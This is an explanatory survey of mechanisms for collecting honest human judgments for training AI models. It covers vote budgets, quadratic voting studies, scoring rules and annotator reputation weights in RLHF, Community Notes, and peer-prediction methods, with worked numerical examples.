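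In the original version of quadratic voting, people buy votes with money. Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl prove in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) that its outcomes approach the highest possible total benefit to voters as the number of voters grows. They also show that most voters have nearly the same influence per vote. These findings don't cover votes bought with free credits. Money has other uses, so the amount a person spends shows how much the whole vote matters to them. Free credits are worthless afterwards, so someone with a mild interest in every issue will spend the same 100 credits as someone whose livelihood is at stake. Their votes show which issues each person cares about most, but can't be used to compare how much different people care.

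Casella and Sanchez (2019), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, noted that no theory yet described how people should vote when they spread free credits over several elections. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) has since studied that setting. Kaplow and Kominers (2017), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, doubt that such theories will predict much, because they expect social and psychological forces to shape votes far more than strategic calculation does.

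### How the list of questions sets the value of a vote

With any fixed budget, the value of a vote depends on what else is on the ballot. Suppose a contributor cares only about privacy and has 100 credits. If the list has one privacy principle, they can give it ten votes. If the organiser splits it into four narrower principles, the contributor can give each only five votes. An opponent who cares about only one of the four can still put ten votes against it.

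An organiser can also drain a group's credits by adding proposals that the group has to defeat. A voter can cast five votes on each of four equally important issues, but only 2.5 on each of 16. Any public process therefore has to settle who controls the list. With hired annotators, the developer's choice of pairs for each batch has a similar effect. An annotator whose 20 pairs include 12 about abortion has to ration strong marks much more tightly than one whose batch is mostly about formatting, so the same mark means different things in the two batches.

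### Tests with people's own opinions

*Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) compared quadratic voting with ordinary rating scales in an online survey of registered US voters. Participants gave their views on ten policies, including abortion, the minimum wage and deportation. One group of 1,095 used a seven-point scale, another group of 1,048 divided 100 credits among the policies, and a third group of 1,055 did both. A market research company rewarded participants for completing the survey with points they could exchange for items. Their answers did not affect this reward or decide anything.

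| | Rating scale | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent answering | 102 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Average number of revised answers | 1 | 5 |
| People with strong views on at least eight policies | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Average rating of the survey, out of 10 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

The third row covers the people who used both methods and counts three or more quadratic votes as a strong view. Casting three votes on each of ten items uses only 90 credits, so the budget let everyone express strong views on everything.

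The researchers also asked which issues people wanted more information about so that they could take action. Strong support predicted this interest equally well under both methods, at about 42%. But under quadratic voting, strong supporters who cast more than three votes were more likely to want information than those who cast three. This suggests that the extra votes recorded real differences in commitment, although ticking a box is only a weak sign that somebody will act.

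The budget may also have led people to vote on issues they had no opinion about. Surprisingly few people cast zero votes on an issue, and Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some were using up leftover credits. In a public consultation, those votes would be counted as real opinions. Letting people return unused credits might help. Since no payment depended on the answers, the finding that people think harder with a budget should carry over to other unpaid surveys. But the answers did not affect any decision either, so nobody had a strategic reason to lie, and the study did not test whether the budget keeps people honest.

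In 2016, Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians through Mechanical Turk and asked about four proposals for the state ballot, on bilingual teaching, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public borrowing. Roughly half the participants received one bonus vote on top of their regular votes. The others used a simplified quadratic system and could cast four ordinary votes, one vote of double weight, or something in between. As a small stake, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation working in favour of each proposal that passed. This gave participants a reason to care about the result without paying them for a particular answer.

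Participants also divided 100 points among the proposals to show how important each was to them. According to the best-fitting model, 63% of people gave the bonus vote to their highest priority, 23% chose more or less at random, and only 4% gave it to the closest contest. Strategic voting like that in the privacy example was therefore rare, perhaps because participants had little idea which contests would be close.

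All four proposals had the same result as under majority voting. To see what might happen in other electorates, the researchers drew 10,000 simulated groups from each sample. On average, both systems produced somewhat more total benefit than majority voting, but the differences were not statistically significant. Among the simulations in which a minority won on at least one proposal, total benefit was lower than under majority voting in 11% with storable votes and 31% with quadratic voting. After the researchers adjusted the two samples to make opinion on immigration more alike, the figures were 22% and 17%, so the experiment doesn't show which system lowers total benefit less often. These estimates also rely on the accuracy of the 100-point importance ratings, which participants had no incentive to give honestly.

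### Use by public bodies and for AI models

RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* describes a pilot in which residents used quadratic voting to choose among local spending proposals in Harlem. One $1,000 proposal received 136 votes. RadicalxChange, which promotes quadratic voting, concluded that the method was secure and practical for local government. A real vote like this can show that people are able to use the system, but not whether they voted honestly, because there is no separate record of what they wanted.

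In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) also used quadratic voting, to ask 114 US adults how a model should interpret political videos. Participants looked at GPT-4's account of a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it with a chatbot and with each other, and then voted on four options: keep the current model, provide more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or analyse the speakers' emotions. Each participant received a flat $30.

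Two groups used quadratic voting and two used weighted voting, in which each additional vote takes the same number of tokens. Under each method, one group shared voting tokens equally, and in the other a fifth of the participants held 80% of them. Sharma and colleagues report that the voting method significantly influenced outcomes, but all four groups ranked the options in the same order by average share of tokens, with more facts first and keeping the current model last. When tokens were shared equally, more facts received 43% of them under quadratic voting and 39% under weighted voting, a small gap for groups of fewer than 30 people.

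The clearer difference was in participants' trust in the process, which was higher with both quadratic voting and equal tokens. Participants received a flat fee, which makes this finding relevant to unpaid consultations, but the study did not measure honesty. It also put all four options in a single contest, so participants did not have to trade influence on one decision for influence on another. Nor did it involve the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. Some participants doubted that developers would act on the result, which would remove the reason to ration votes carefully.

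## Scoring rules and reputation weights

A score can give annotators a reason to answer carefully even if they don't care which answer wins, which a vote budget can't do. This works only if they want a good score and the developer can later check their answers against something. The developer can reward good scores with money, standing, or influence over later decisions.

### The quadratic scoring rule

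Suppose an annotator thinks there is a 70% chance that a user will prefer response A to response B. The developer asks for that probability and then shows both responses to a user. The result counts as 1 if the user prefers A and 0 otherwise, and the annotator's penalty is the squared gap between the report and the result. For someone who believes $p$ and reports $q$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

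The term $p(1-p)$ comes from the event's uncertainty, so the annotator's report doesn't affect it. The other term is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so only an honest report minimizes the expected penalty. The annotator in the example expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for 0.5, and 0.30 for 1.

A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and some natural-looking alternatives lack it. If the penalty is the plain gap instead of its square, the same annotator expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting honestly and 0.30 for reporting 1. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives an example with two forecasters, one certain that an event will happen and one who puts its probability at 49%. Under the plain gap, the second does best by reporting 0. Weighting the two reports equally then produces a tie, although the forecasters'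 real beliefs clearly favour the event. Roughgarden and Schrijvers note that FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined election polls, was rating pollsters mainly by their plain error at the time.

Grading in bands also fails to reward honest reports. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* considers a rule that gives 1 mark to a report within 0.2 of the result (0 or 1), half a mark to one within 0.5, and nothing beyond that. Someone who thinks a result of 1 is 60% likely expects 0.3 marks for reporting 60% and 0.6 for reporting 80% or more.

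### Paying the score in influence

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, apply the quadratic rule to RLHF without using money. Training proceeds in rounds, perhaps one a week:

1. The developer shows every annotator the same batch of response pairs, and each annotator reports how likely the first response in each pair is to be preferred.
2. The developer takes a weighted average of the reports and trains the model on it.
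3. Customers use the model, the developer learns which response they prefer in each pair, and the annotators' weights change accordingly.

Everyone starts with a weight of 1. If annotator $i$ reported $q_{ij}$ on pair $j$ and the result was $o_j$, their weight after a round of $m$ pairs is

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i\left(1 - \alpha\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(q_{ij}-o_j)^2\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size that controls how harshly errors count. Roughgarden and Schrijvers had already shown that an update of this kind is truthful for forecasters who care about their weight. The annotator expects to lose $\alpha$ times the quadratic penalty, so honesty keeps the most weight whatever the others report. Each new weight is a multiple of the last, so honesty is also best over many rounds if today's answers don't affect later results. In real training they may do so slightly, because the answers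 shape the model that writes the next responses.

Hao and Duan judge the method by its *regret*, which is how much larger the squared error of the weighted average is than the error of the single most accurate annotator. With $N$ annotators and $T$ rounds, they prove that a suitable step size keeps the average regret per round below

$$3\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}$$

This limit shrinks slowly to zero as the rounds accumulate. For five annotators and 100 rounds it is 0.27, while a developer who ignores the annotators and guesses 0.5 every time has a squared error of 0.25. Reaching 0.027 takes 10,000 rounds, or about 190 years of weekly updates. The limit describes the worst case, and the method may learn much faster in practice.

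Hao and Duan tested their method in simulation. They used Reddit posts that a model had to summarise, but generated both the annotators' preferences and the customers' verdicts at random. With five annotators and 100 rounds of 50 pairs, the more accurate annotators kept more weight. In a larger simulation with 100 annotators, average regret fell towards zero under the new method but not under a plain mean or a median.

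The 2026 extension fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, to judge whether radio channels were busy, using a stored dataset of about 500,000 transmissions. The weighting method beat a median and several other ways of combining the reports. These tests used no human annotators, so they measure how well the weights identify accurate reports but not whether influence makes people honest.

The extension also proves that if the developer's check is wrong at most 5% of the time, an annotator's best report is still within 0.05 of their belief. It also proves that an accurate newcomer can overtake an established annotator. With a step size of 0.12, a newcomer whose average squared error is 0.2 lower than the established annotator's needs up to 96 rounds to overcome a tenfold disadvantage in weight.

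### Weight, share and rank

These proofs assume that annotators want as much weight as possible. But an annotator's influence depends on their share of the total weight, as *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) points out, and that share also depends on how well the other annotators do.

Suppose an annotator thinks a result is a coin toss, while four others with equal weight are certain it will be 1. With a step size of 0.12, the four lose nothing if they are right and 12% of their weight if they are wrong. A good score is worth more to the fifth annotator when the others do badly, so that person gets the largest expected share by reporting 0.48 instead of 0.5. The distortion is small here, but the method is no longer strictly truthful. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, describe a repair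 from Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*:

$$\text{new share} = \text{old share} \times \big(1 - \eta\,(\text{own penalty} - \text{weighted average penalty})\big)$$

where $\eta$ is again a step size. Shares always add up to 1, and a lower penalty always increases a person's share by an amount that doesn't depend on how the others did. Freeman and colleagues tested their rules on stored FiveThirtyEight data and found regret comparable to that of standard methods that aren't truthful.

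Competing for rank causes a bigger distortion. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) discusses earlier work showing that forecasters who care about their relative rank usually want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. It cites a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results as a real example. A developer who invited only the ten best-scoring annotators to the next round would create a similar contest, even if the score were proper.

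Hao and Duan's criticism of the median also depends on what people want. They assume that an annotator gains influence only when the median selects their report. If everyone else reports 0.6, an honest report of 0.3 has no chance of selection, so an annotator who believes 0.3 reports 0.6 too. The group can settle on any number this way, even one nobody believes. This doesn't contradict Moulin's theorem, which concerns people who want the *result* to be close to their ideal and don't mind whose report produces it. The extension still lists the median among untruthful methods, but its argument that a median wastes expertise holds even if everyone is honest.

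A contributor who wants influence in order to change a particular result could answer honestly for months and then lie about the few questions they care about. In a round of 50 pairs with a step size of 0.12, even the worst possible answer on one pair lowers a person's weight by at most 0.24%. The proofs don't rule out this strategy, because they assume people want weight for its own sake.

### Value judgments have no outcome

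A scoring rule grades an answer against a result, but a judgment about what a model *should* do has no result to check it against. Hao and Duan use customers' preferences as the result, which turns a question about values into a forecast of what customers will like.

Suppose 90% of customers favour an option, and the developer checks each report against the preference of a randomly chosen customer. If every question is like this and the step size is 0.12, the expected weights are:

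| Report | Expected squared error | Weight kept per round | Weight left after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 98.9% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 97.0% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 91.2% | 1% |

If one of ten annotators reports 0.1 and the others report 0.9, the dissenter's share of the total weight falls from 10% to about 0.2%. The dissenter may know what customers like and think the customers are wrong. To keep their influence, the dissenter has to report what they expect the majority to say instead of their own view.

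Whether this matters depends on which of Coyne's three roles the annotator has. Someone supplying evidence about customers' tastes or a community's standards ought to report 0.9, whatever they personally think, so the rule rewards the right answer. Under extension, the developer could score reports against the designers' own later decisions. But if annotators have authority to help decide what the model does, the rule penalizes dissent as inaccuracy. The low-regret guarantee also loses its meaning, because it is defined relative to the most accurate annotator, and no annotator is the most accurate when the question is whose values should count.

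The 2026 extension avoids the difficulty by asking workers factual questions. They report on traffic or radio channels, and the platform later checks their answers against records such as those from nearly 40,000 sensors under California's roads. But such verification is, in the paper's words, "unavailable in generic crowdsourcing tasks".

A developer could still score the factual parts of a value dispute. Contributors might disagree about whether a model should answer questions about drug doses partly because they expect different numbers of people to misuse the answers. The developer could score their forecasts of misuse and separately ask how much misuse would be acceptable, leaving those answers unscored. Peer prediction is designed to work without an observed outcome, by scoring each person's answers against other people's.

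### Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, is a working reputation system for contested judgments. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. Stanford's chapter explains how the system looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. In slightly simplified notation, it models rater $i$'s rating of note $j$ as

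$$\text{rating}_{ij} \approx \mu + a_i + b_j + p_i q_j$$

Here $\mu$ is the general level of ratings, $a_i$ is how generous the rater is, and $b_j$ is the quality of the note. The last term is large when the rater's outlook, $p_i$, matches the note's slant, $q_j$. The system estimates all of these from the ratings and selects a note if $b_j$ is high enough.

Suppose 80 raters have an outlook of −1 and 20 have an outlook of +1. Leaving out $\mu$ and $a_i$, the estimates for two notes would be:

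| | Rating from the 80 | Rating from the 20 | Plain average | Slant | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Note 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

A plain average would rank note 1 higher, which one side loves and the other rejects. The formula attributes much of note 1's support to slant and ranks note 2 higher.

A rater's reputation matters here because the system uses their past ratings to estimate their outlook, and uses that estimate to interpret their next rating. New contributors also have to earn the right to write notes, by rating existing ones until enough of their ratings have matched the verdicts those notes eventually received. This rewards volunteers with access instead of money, but it also gives them a reason to predict the verdict, much as Hao and Duan's weights do. Here, though, a verdict requires support from both sides, so siding with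 the larger group isn't enough to predict it.

The formula makes blind partisanship less effective, since praise that a rater gives to everything from their own side is weak evidence of a note's quality. But it also gives each side something close to a veto. If the 20 raters agree to mark down an accurate note that embarrasses them, the note will look like note 1. Over time, a group could also disguise its real views by rating unimportant notes against them. Its support for a note it cares about would then appear to come from both sides.

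Stanford's chapter demonstrates the method on synthetic ratings and finds that its advantage over plain averaging is largest when notes are polarising. This supports the arithmetic, but the simulated raters follow the model's own assumptions, so the results can't show how well the system resists people trying to beat it.

### Scoring rules tested on people

Even when there is a result to score, people may not respond to a proper rule as the theory predicts. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested one such rule with students at the University of Pittsburgh. The computer picked a red or a blue urn, and participants had to state the chance that it was red. The researchers had told them this chance, for example 8 in 10, so an honest participant only had to repeat it.

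The rule paid in chances of winning an $8 prize instead of in cash. This version of the quadratic rule, known as the binarized scoring rule, makes honesty best even for people who dislike risk. All the participants heard that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. What varied, among groups of about 60, was how much more they learned about the incentives:

| Information about the incentives | False reports | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% |
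|---|---|---|
| The exact chances of winning for every answer | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator that combined them | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Participants who saw the exact figures lied or erred about twice as often as those who saw none. Another group started without the figures and gradually learned them from feedback. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.1% in the last two.

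When people saw the figures, their false reports tended to drift towards 50%. If the chance of red is 80%, an honest report gives a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. The participant seems to gain 15 points and lose only five, but red is four times as likely as blue, so their overall chance falls from 84% to 83%. Under the quadratic rule, small lies always reduce the chance of winning only slightly, and some participants deliberately accepted that reduction for protection against bad luck. Several explained afterwards that a report of 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of winning.

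Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, got very different results. They had people answer alone and in pairs, then checked the pairs' chat messages for signs of deliberate misreporting. When the true chance was 60%, 96.6% of individuals who saw full details of the binarized rule answered correctly, compared with 92.1% of those who saw none. For a coin toss, the figures were 84.8% and 93.7%. Hiding the details therefore had no consistent advantage.

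Eight of the 61 teams that used the binarized rule at least once gave an answer that differed from the belief they had stated in the chat. One pair raised its answer from 90% to 100% after noticing that the higher number seemed to give a better chance of winning. Most errors came on hard questions, and the chats suggested confusion more than strategy. According to the abstract of a talk by Healy at the University of Queensland, people often don't form a precise belief, which resembles the problem of missing opinions that Ghafouri and colleagues found among annotators.

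Healy and Kagel also tried a rule that rewards lying. It paid the most for reporting 0% or 100%, but about 90% of individuals still gave the honest answer of 60%, and so did every team. Some people seem to dislike lying, or don't look for ways to profit from it.

The two studies differed in several ways that could explain the gap. Participants in Pittsburgh clicked on a slider while the figures changed, whereas Healy and Kagel had theirs type a number. Healy and Kagel then ran another version online and concluded that the results were sensitive to the interface. They ask people not to say that the Pittsburgh study failed to replicate. They recommend explaining the rule in the instructions, keeping the details off the answer screen, and telling participants that honesty maximises their expected earnings.

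Both studies offered an $8 bonus that depended on the answer, so neither shows how people respond when scores determine their influence. Annotators could easily still be tempted to play safe, because a report of 0.5 also protects their weight from a large drop. It is less certain that they would stay honest when they could gain by lying, since the studies' participants had no stake in the colour of an urn, but people may care about the answer to a question on abortion. Simpler methods may also be good enough. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, from 190researchblog, describes an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which payment rules designed to reward truthful answers did not always produce better data than simply asking.

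### Rank and recognition as motives

If a score brings neither money nor influence, people may still work for the satisfaction of doing well. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, measured this with 9,861 workers on Mechanical Turk. For a flat fee of $1, each worker spent ten minutes pressing the "a" and "b" keys in turn as fast as possible, earning a point for each pair. The researchers randomly assigned workers different reasons to try hard.

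Three groups had no financial reason to score well. Workers in the first heard that they would later see how they had done relative to others, those in the second that many earlier participants had scored over 2,000, and those in the third that the researchers were interested in the results and wanted them to do their best. These messages raised effort by 15% to 21% compared with telling workers only that their score wouldn't affect their pay. The message about earlier participants raised effort the most.

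Money worked better, even in tiny amounts. A bonus of one cent per 1,000 points, worth a cent or two in total, raised effort by 24%, and one cent per 100 points raised it by 33%. The 208 academics who forecast the results wrongly expected the smaller bonus to backfire.

The three messages did not change anyone's pay, so their effect is direct evidence about motivation that doesn't depend on payment. It is less clear how long the effect lasts, since the task took only ten minutes and nobody received public recognition, such as a named place on a leaderboard. Some workers may also have feared that the researchers would reject their work for a low score, despite promising not to.

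Key presses are much easier to score than judgments of responses. An annotator who hears that others completed 200 comparisons an hour may go faster and think less. Ranking annotators by agreement with each other would encourage them to conform. Ranking them by accuracy requires questions whose answers the developer already knows, such as golden questions, or can check later.

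## Peer prediction: scoring answers against other people's answers

A developer with no known answer or later result to check against can still compare annotators with one another. Peer prediction scores each answer by its statistical relation to other people's answers. A person's best answer therefore depends on what the others report, so these methods are not strategyproof. They offer only a truthful equilibrium, in which honesty is a best response if everyone else is honest. There are usually also lazy equilibria, in which people answer with little effort.

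### Simple agreement

The simplest rule, output agreement, gives an annotator one point for matching another annotator picked at random, and nothing otherwise. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) shows that honesty is an equilibrium under this rule if people always think their own answer is also the most likely answer from someone else. Two people counting the customers in a restaurant at the same moment would meet this condition. Someone who dislikes a product with excellent reviews might not, because they may still believe most buyers are satisfied.

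Suppose an annotator thinks a model should refuse a certain request and expects 30% of the other annotators to agree. An honest answer has a 30% chance of matching and earning the point, and the opposite answer has a 70% chance, so the annotator does best by giving the answer they expect to be more common. Annotators who don't read the requests at all can do even better if they all choose the first option every time, because they then always match.

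Faltings and colleagues' own rule, the Peer Truth Serum, gives more points for matching on a rarer answer. The developer publishes the share of past reports that gave each answer, then divides the one point for a match by the matched answer's share. If 20% of past reports were "refuse" and 80% were "answer", two annotators who match on "refuse" get 1/0.2 = 5 points each, and two who match on "answer" get 1/0.8 = 1.25 each. The dissenter now expects 1.5 points for answering honestly and 0.875 for going along with the majority. Someone who knows only the published shares expects one point whichever answer they give.

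This works if holding a view raises a person's estimate of how common that view is by a larger factor than it raises their estimate for any other view. Everyone must also start with beliefs close to the published shares. If the shares are wrong, people may all pick an answer that looks under-reported, whatever they think of the request. If the annotators agreed to say "refuse" every time, each would earn five points per item until the published shares were updated.

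### Subtracting agreement on unrelated items

An annotator who always gives the same answer will match a like-minded colleague on any two items, including two that have nothing to do with each other. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, used this to separate careful agreement from blind agreement. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, describe a version with three steps:

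1. Give two annotators overlapping batches in random order, without telling them which items they share.
2. Choose a shared item, and add a point if their answers match.
3. Choose one other item from each batch, making sure the two are different, and subtract a point if the answers to those match.

Suppose two honest annotators would both say "refuse" on 40% of items, both say "answer" on 30%, and disagree on the other 30%. Each then says "refuse" 55% of the time.

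| Behaviour | Match on the same item | Match on different items | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 70% | 50.5% | 0.195 |
| One is honest, the other always says "refuse" | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Both always say "refuse" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both report the opposite of what they think | 70% | 50.5% | 0.195 |

Annotators earn more by answering honestly than by any strategy that ignores the items. They would earn just as much if they all reversed every answer, but they would have to coordinate for no extra pay. The method needs only two annotators and three items, and annotators don't have to predict what others will say.

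It does require the items to look alike in advance, so that nothing except an annotator's judgment distinguishes them. Pairs of chatbot responses differ in many visible ways. Suppose the longer response comes first in half the pairs, and two annotators always choose the longer one. They match on every shared item and on half of the unrelated ones, which gives them a score of 0.5, far higher than the score for careful judgment in the table. They can do this without talking to each other, because length is an obvious cue. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge that people might coordinate on an unintended signal, and cite a proposal to counter this by checking a random fraction of reports against known answers.

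#### More than two answers

With three or more possible answers, annotators can raise their scores by merging some of them. Suppose they label responses "harmless", "mildly harmful" or "seriously harmful", and use the first label half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. Two honest annotators give the same item the same label 66% of the time, and 18% of the time one says "mildly harmful" where the other says "seriously harmful". Their labels on unrelated items match 37.5% of the time, so they score 0.66 − 0.375 = 0.285. If both instead write "mildly harmful" whenever they see any harm, they match on 84% of shared items and 50% of unrelated ones. Their score rises to 0.34, but the developer can no longer tell mild harm from serious harm.

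Shnayder and colleagues' solution, Correlated Agreement, gives the point for any two labels that occur together on the same item more often than chance would produce. In this example "mild" and "serious" would count as matching, so honest annotators would also score 0.34. Shnayder and colleagues prove that under this rule no strategy scores higher than honesty, and that strategies which ignore the items always score lower. But merging the labels ties with honesty here, so annotators gain nothing by recording how serious the harm is.

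To see how often the problem arises, Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 assessments that students on 17 online courses had made of each other's work. The original rule requires that seeing one grade makes every other grade less likely from a second marker. This held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. One marker's grade tended to make neighbouring grades more likely from a second, as it probably would on a five-point scale of helpfulness. Shnayder and colleagues assumed that these existing grades were roughly honest, and the students had not worked under either rule.

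A developer who doesn't know which labels tend to go together can estimate this from the annotators' reports. Shnayder and colleagues split the items in half and use each half to set the matching rule for the other, so no answer affects the rule that scores it. Annotators can still influence that rule through their answers on the other half, but Shnayder and colleagues prove that, with enough items, lying is very unlikely to earn noticeably more than honesty. The number of items needed grows with the cube of the number of possible labels.

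### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, compares answers with people's expectations instead of with agreement on other items. Each participant gives their own answer and predicts what percentage of people will give each answer. The answer then earns

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{\text{share of people who gave the answer}}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted shares}}$$

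Suppose 30% of contributors say that a model should refuse a request, and the typical prediction was 20%. "Refuse" scores log(30/20), or about 0.41, because it was more common than people expected. "Answer" scores log(70/80), or about −0.13, because it was less common than expected. A full version of the method also scores the predictions, using a logarithmic proper scoring rule.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, use a survey question about exaggerating tax deductions to explain why this scoring method should reward honesty. People who exaggerate think that exaggerating is more common than other people think it is, so they expect the average prediction to be too low and their own honest answer to be more common than predicted. People who don't exaggerate reason the same way about their own answer.

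The chatbot example shows the same effect in numbers. Suppose contributors who favour refusal believe that 30% of people agree with them, while those who favour answering put that figure at 17%. If both sides know that this difference exists, they expect the following scores:

| | Expected score for "refuse" | Expected score for "answer" |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor who favours refusal | 0.40 | −0.12 |
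| Contributor who favours answering | −0.10 | 0.03 |

Each contributor expects to do better by answering honestly, including those who favour refusal and know they are in the minority. Under output agreement, those contributors would have expected to do better by hiding their view.

Peer prediction depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Weaver and Prelec cite a 1977 experiment in which researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Those who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be. Dozens of later studies found the same pattern on other topics.

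The pattern may be weak on much-debated questions, because people already know how opinion divides. If a published poll has convinced every contributor that exactly 30% favour refusal, they all predict 30% and both answers earn log 1, which is zero. The truth serum then gives nobody a reason to be honest. Incentives are likely to be stronger for unfamiliar questions, such as how a model should treat a user who says they are grieving, than for abortion or gun control.

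The theorem also assumes that everyone starts from the same prior belief and updates it by the rules of probability, so two people with the same opinion should make identical predictions. Weaver and Prelec, who ran several experiments with the method, acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Predictions vary a good deal among people with the same opinion, and they doubt that people really form a prior belief before consulting their own preferences.

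Shnayder and colleagues prefer methods that ask only for answers, because forms for collecting predictions are cumbersome and people are "notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities". A contributor voting on 20 principles could reasonably make 20 predictions, but an annotator comparing hundreds of responses a day would find it a heavy burden.

### A bonus and a penalty for comparisons

Developers collect most preference data as comparisons. The multi-item method doesn't fit these well because the pairs are related. If people prefer response A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a scoring rule on this relationship.

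The rule needs three responses to the same prompt, $a$, $a'$ and $a''$, and three annotators. Annotator $i$ compares $a$ with $a'$, annotator $j$ compares $a''$ with $a'$, and annotator $k$ compares $a''$ with $a$. Each reports 1 for preferring the response named first and −1 for preferring the other. Annotator $i$ receives

$$M_i = s_i s_j - s_i s_k$$

where $s_i$, $s_j$ and $s_k$ are the three reports. The left-hand product is a bonus for agreeing with $j$, and the right-hand one is a penalty for agreeing with $k$. The total can be 2, 0 or −2.

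If annotator $i$ prefers $a$ to $a'$, that suggests that $a$ is good and $a'$ is poor. An average third response should then be more likely to beat $a'$ than $a$. Suppose the annotator puts these chances at 60% and 40%. Then $s_j$ averages 0.2 and $s_k$ averages −0.2, so an honest report earns 0.4 on average and a false one earns −0.4. An annotator who expects the other two to answer at random, or always to pick the first response, expects to earn zero on average from either report.

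Chen and colleagues' proof assumes *strong stochastic transitivity*. If 60% of people would choose A over B, and 70% would choose B over C, then more than 70% must choose A over C. The Bradley-Terry model has this property. The proof also assumes that the probabilities are the same whichever annotator judges a pair. Under these conditions, each annotator does strictly best by answering honestly if the others do. Honest answering by everyone also pays at least as much as any other equilibrium in which all annotators use the same strategy, and the only one that pays equally is the one in which everyone reverses their answers.

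An annotator needs to judge only one pair, but the developer must collect comparisons that complete the triangles. This can require up to six times as many comparisons as the developer would otherwise want.

#### Sushi and Lady Gaga

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on two existing datasets. One holds people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They chose 249 women aged 30 to 49 who had spent more than 300 seconds on the task, most of whom had grown up in the same part of Japan. They narrowed the group this way to avoid serious violations of the transitivity assumption between people. For each woman, they drew three kinds of sushi and two other participants at random, calculated her payment, and averaged it over 100 draws.

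With the real rankings, more than 75% of the women had a positive average payment, compared with about 50% when the researchers replaced everyone's comparisons with coin tosses. Payments also fell when they replaced only one woman's answers.

The other dataset covers 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm and contains no comparisons. The bonus was for matching a friend's answer about whether they listened to a certain artist, and the penalty was for matching a stranger's. For Lady Gaga, whom 32.3% of the users listened to, more than 76% received a positive payment and the average payment was 0.37. With random answers, the average was close to zero.

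These results show that the rule can distinguish real preferences from noise in data that doesn't fit its assumptions perfectly. Whether paying people under the rule would make them more honest remains untested, since nobody in either dataset knew about it or was paid under it. The false answers were also random, so they represent careless annotators better than annotators who would gain from a particular lie. Nearly a quarter of the women would not have earned a positive payment with their real rankings, even after 100 draws in a group selected for being alike.

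#### Acyclic Peer Agreement

Chen and colleagues assume that annotators care only about their payments, and their model leaves out the effort it takes to judge well. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model RLHF comparisons in which annotators choose both how hard to work and whether to tell the truth. They define three properties a good mechanism should have: Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility and Effort Competitiveness. They "hope to prove" that their proposed mechanism, Acyclic Peer Agreement, can satisfy all three. Until there is a proof, developers have no more reason to rely on it than on any other plausible scheme.

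### Lazy equilibria and collusion

For years, the main objection to peer prediction was that it could pay people more for agreeing on nonsense than for telling the truth. Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2005 proof that this is unavoidable when two people answer a single yes-or-no question and report only their answers. They took seriously the worry that a scoring scheme might lead honest people to answer strategically.

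The methods that use several items or comparisons make uninformative agreement unprofitable but not impossible. If everyone else answers without looking, a careful annotator does more work than a careless one for the same average score of zero. An annotator who thinks most colleagues are answering without looking therefore has no reason to be careful. A developer could break this pattern by making sure some of the comparison answers come from people known to be careful.

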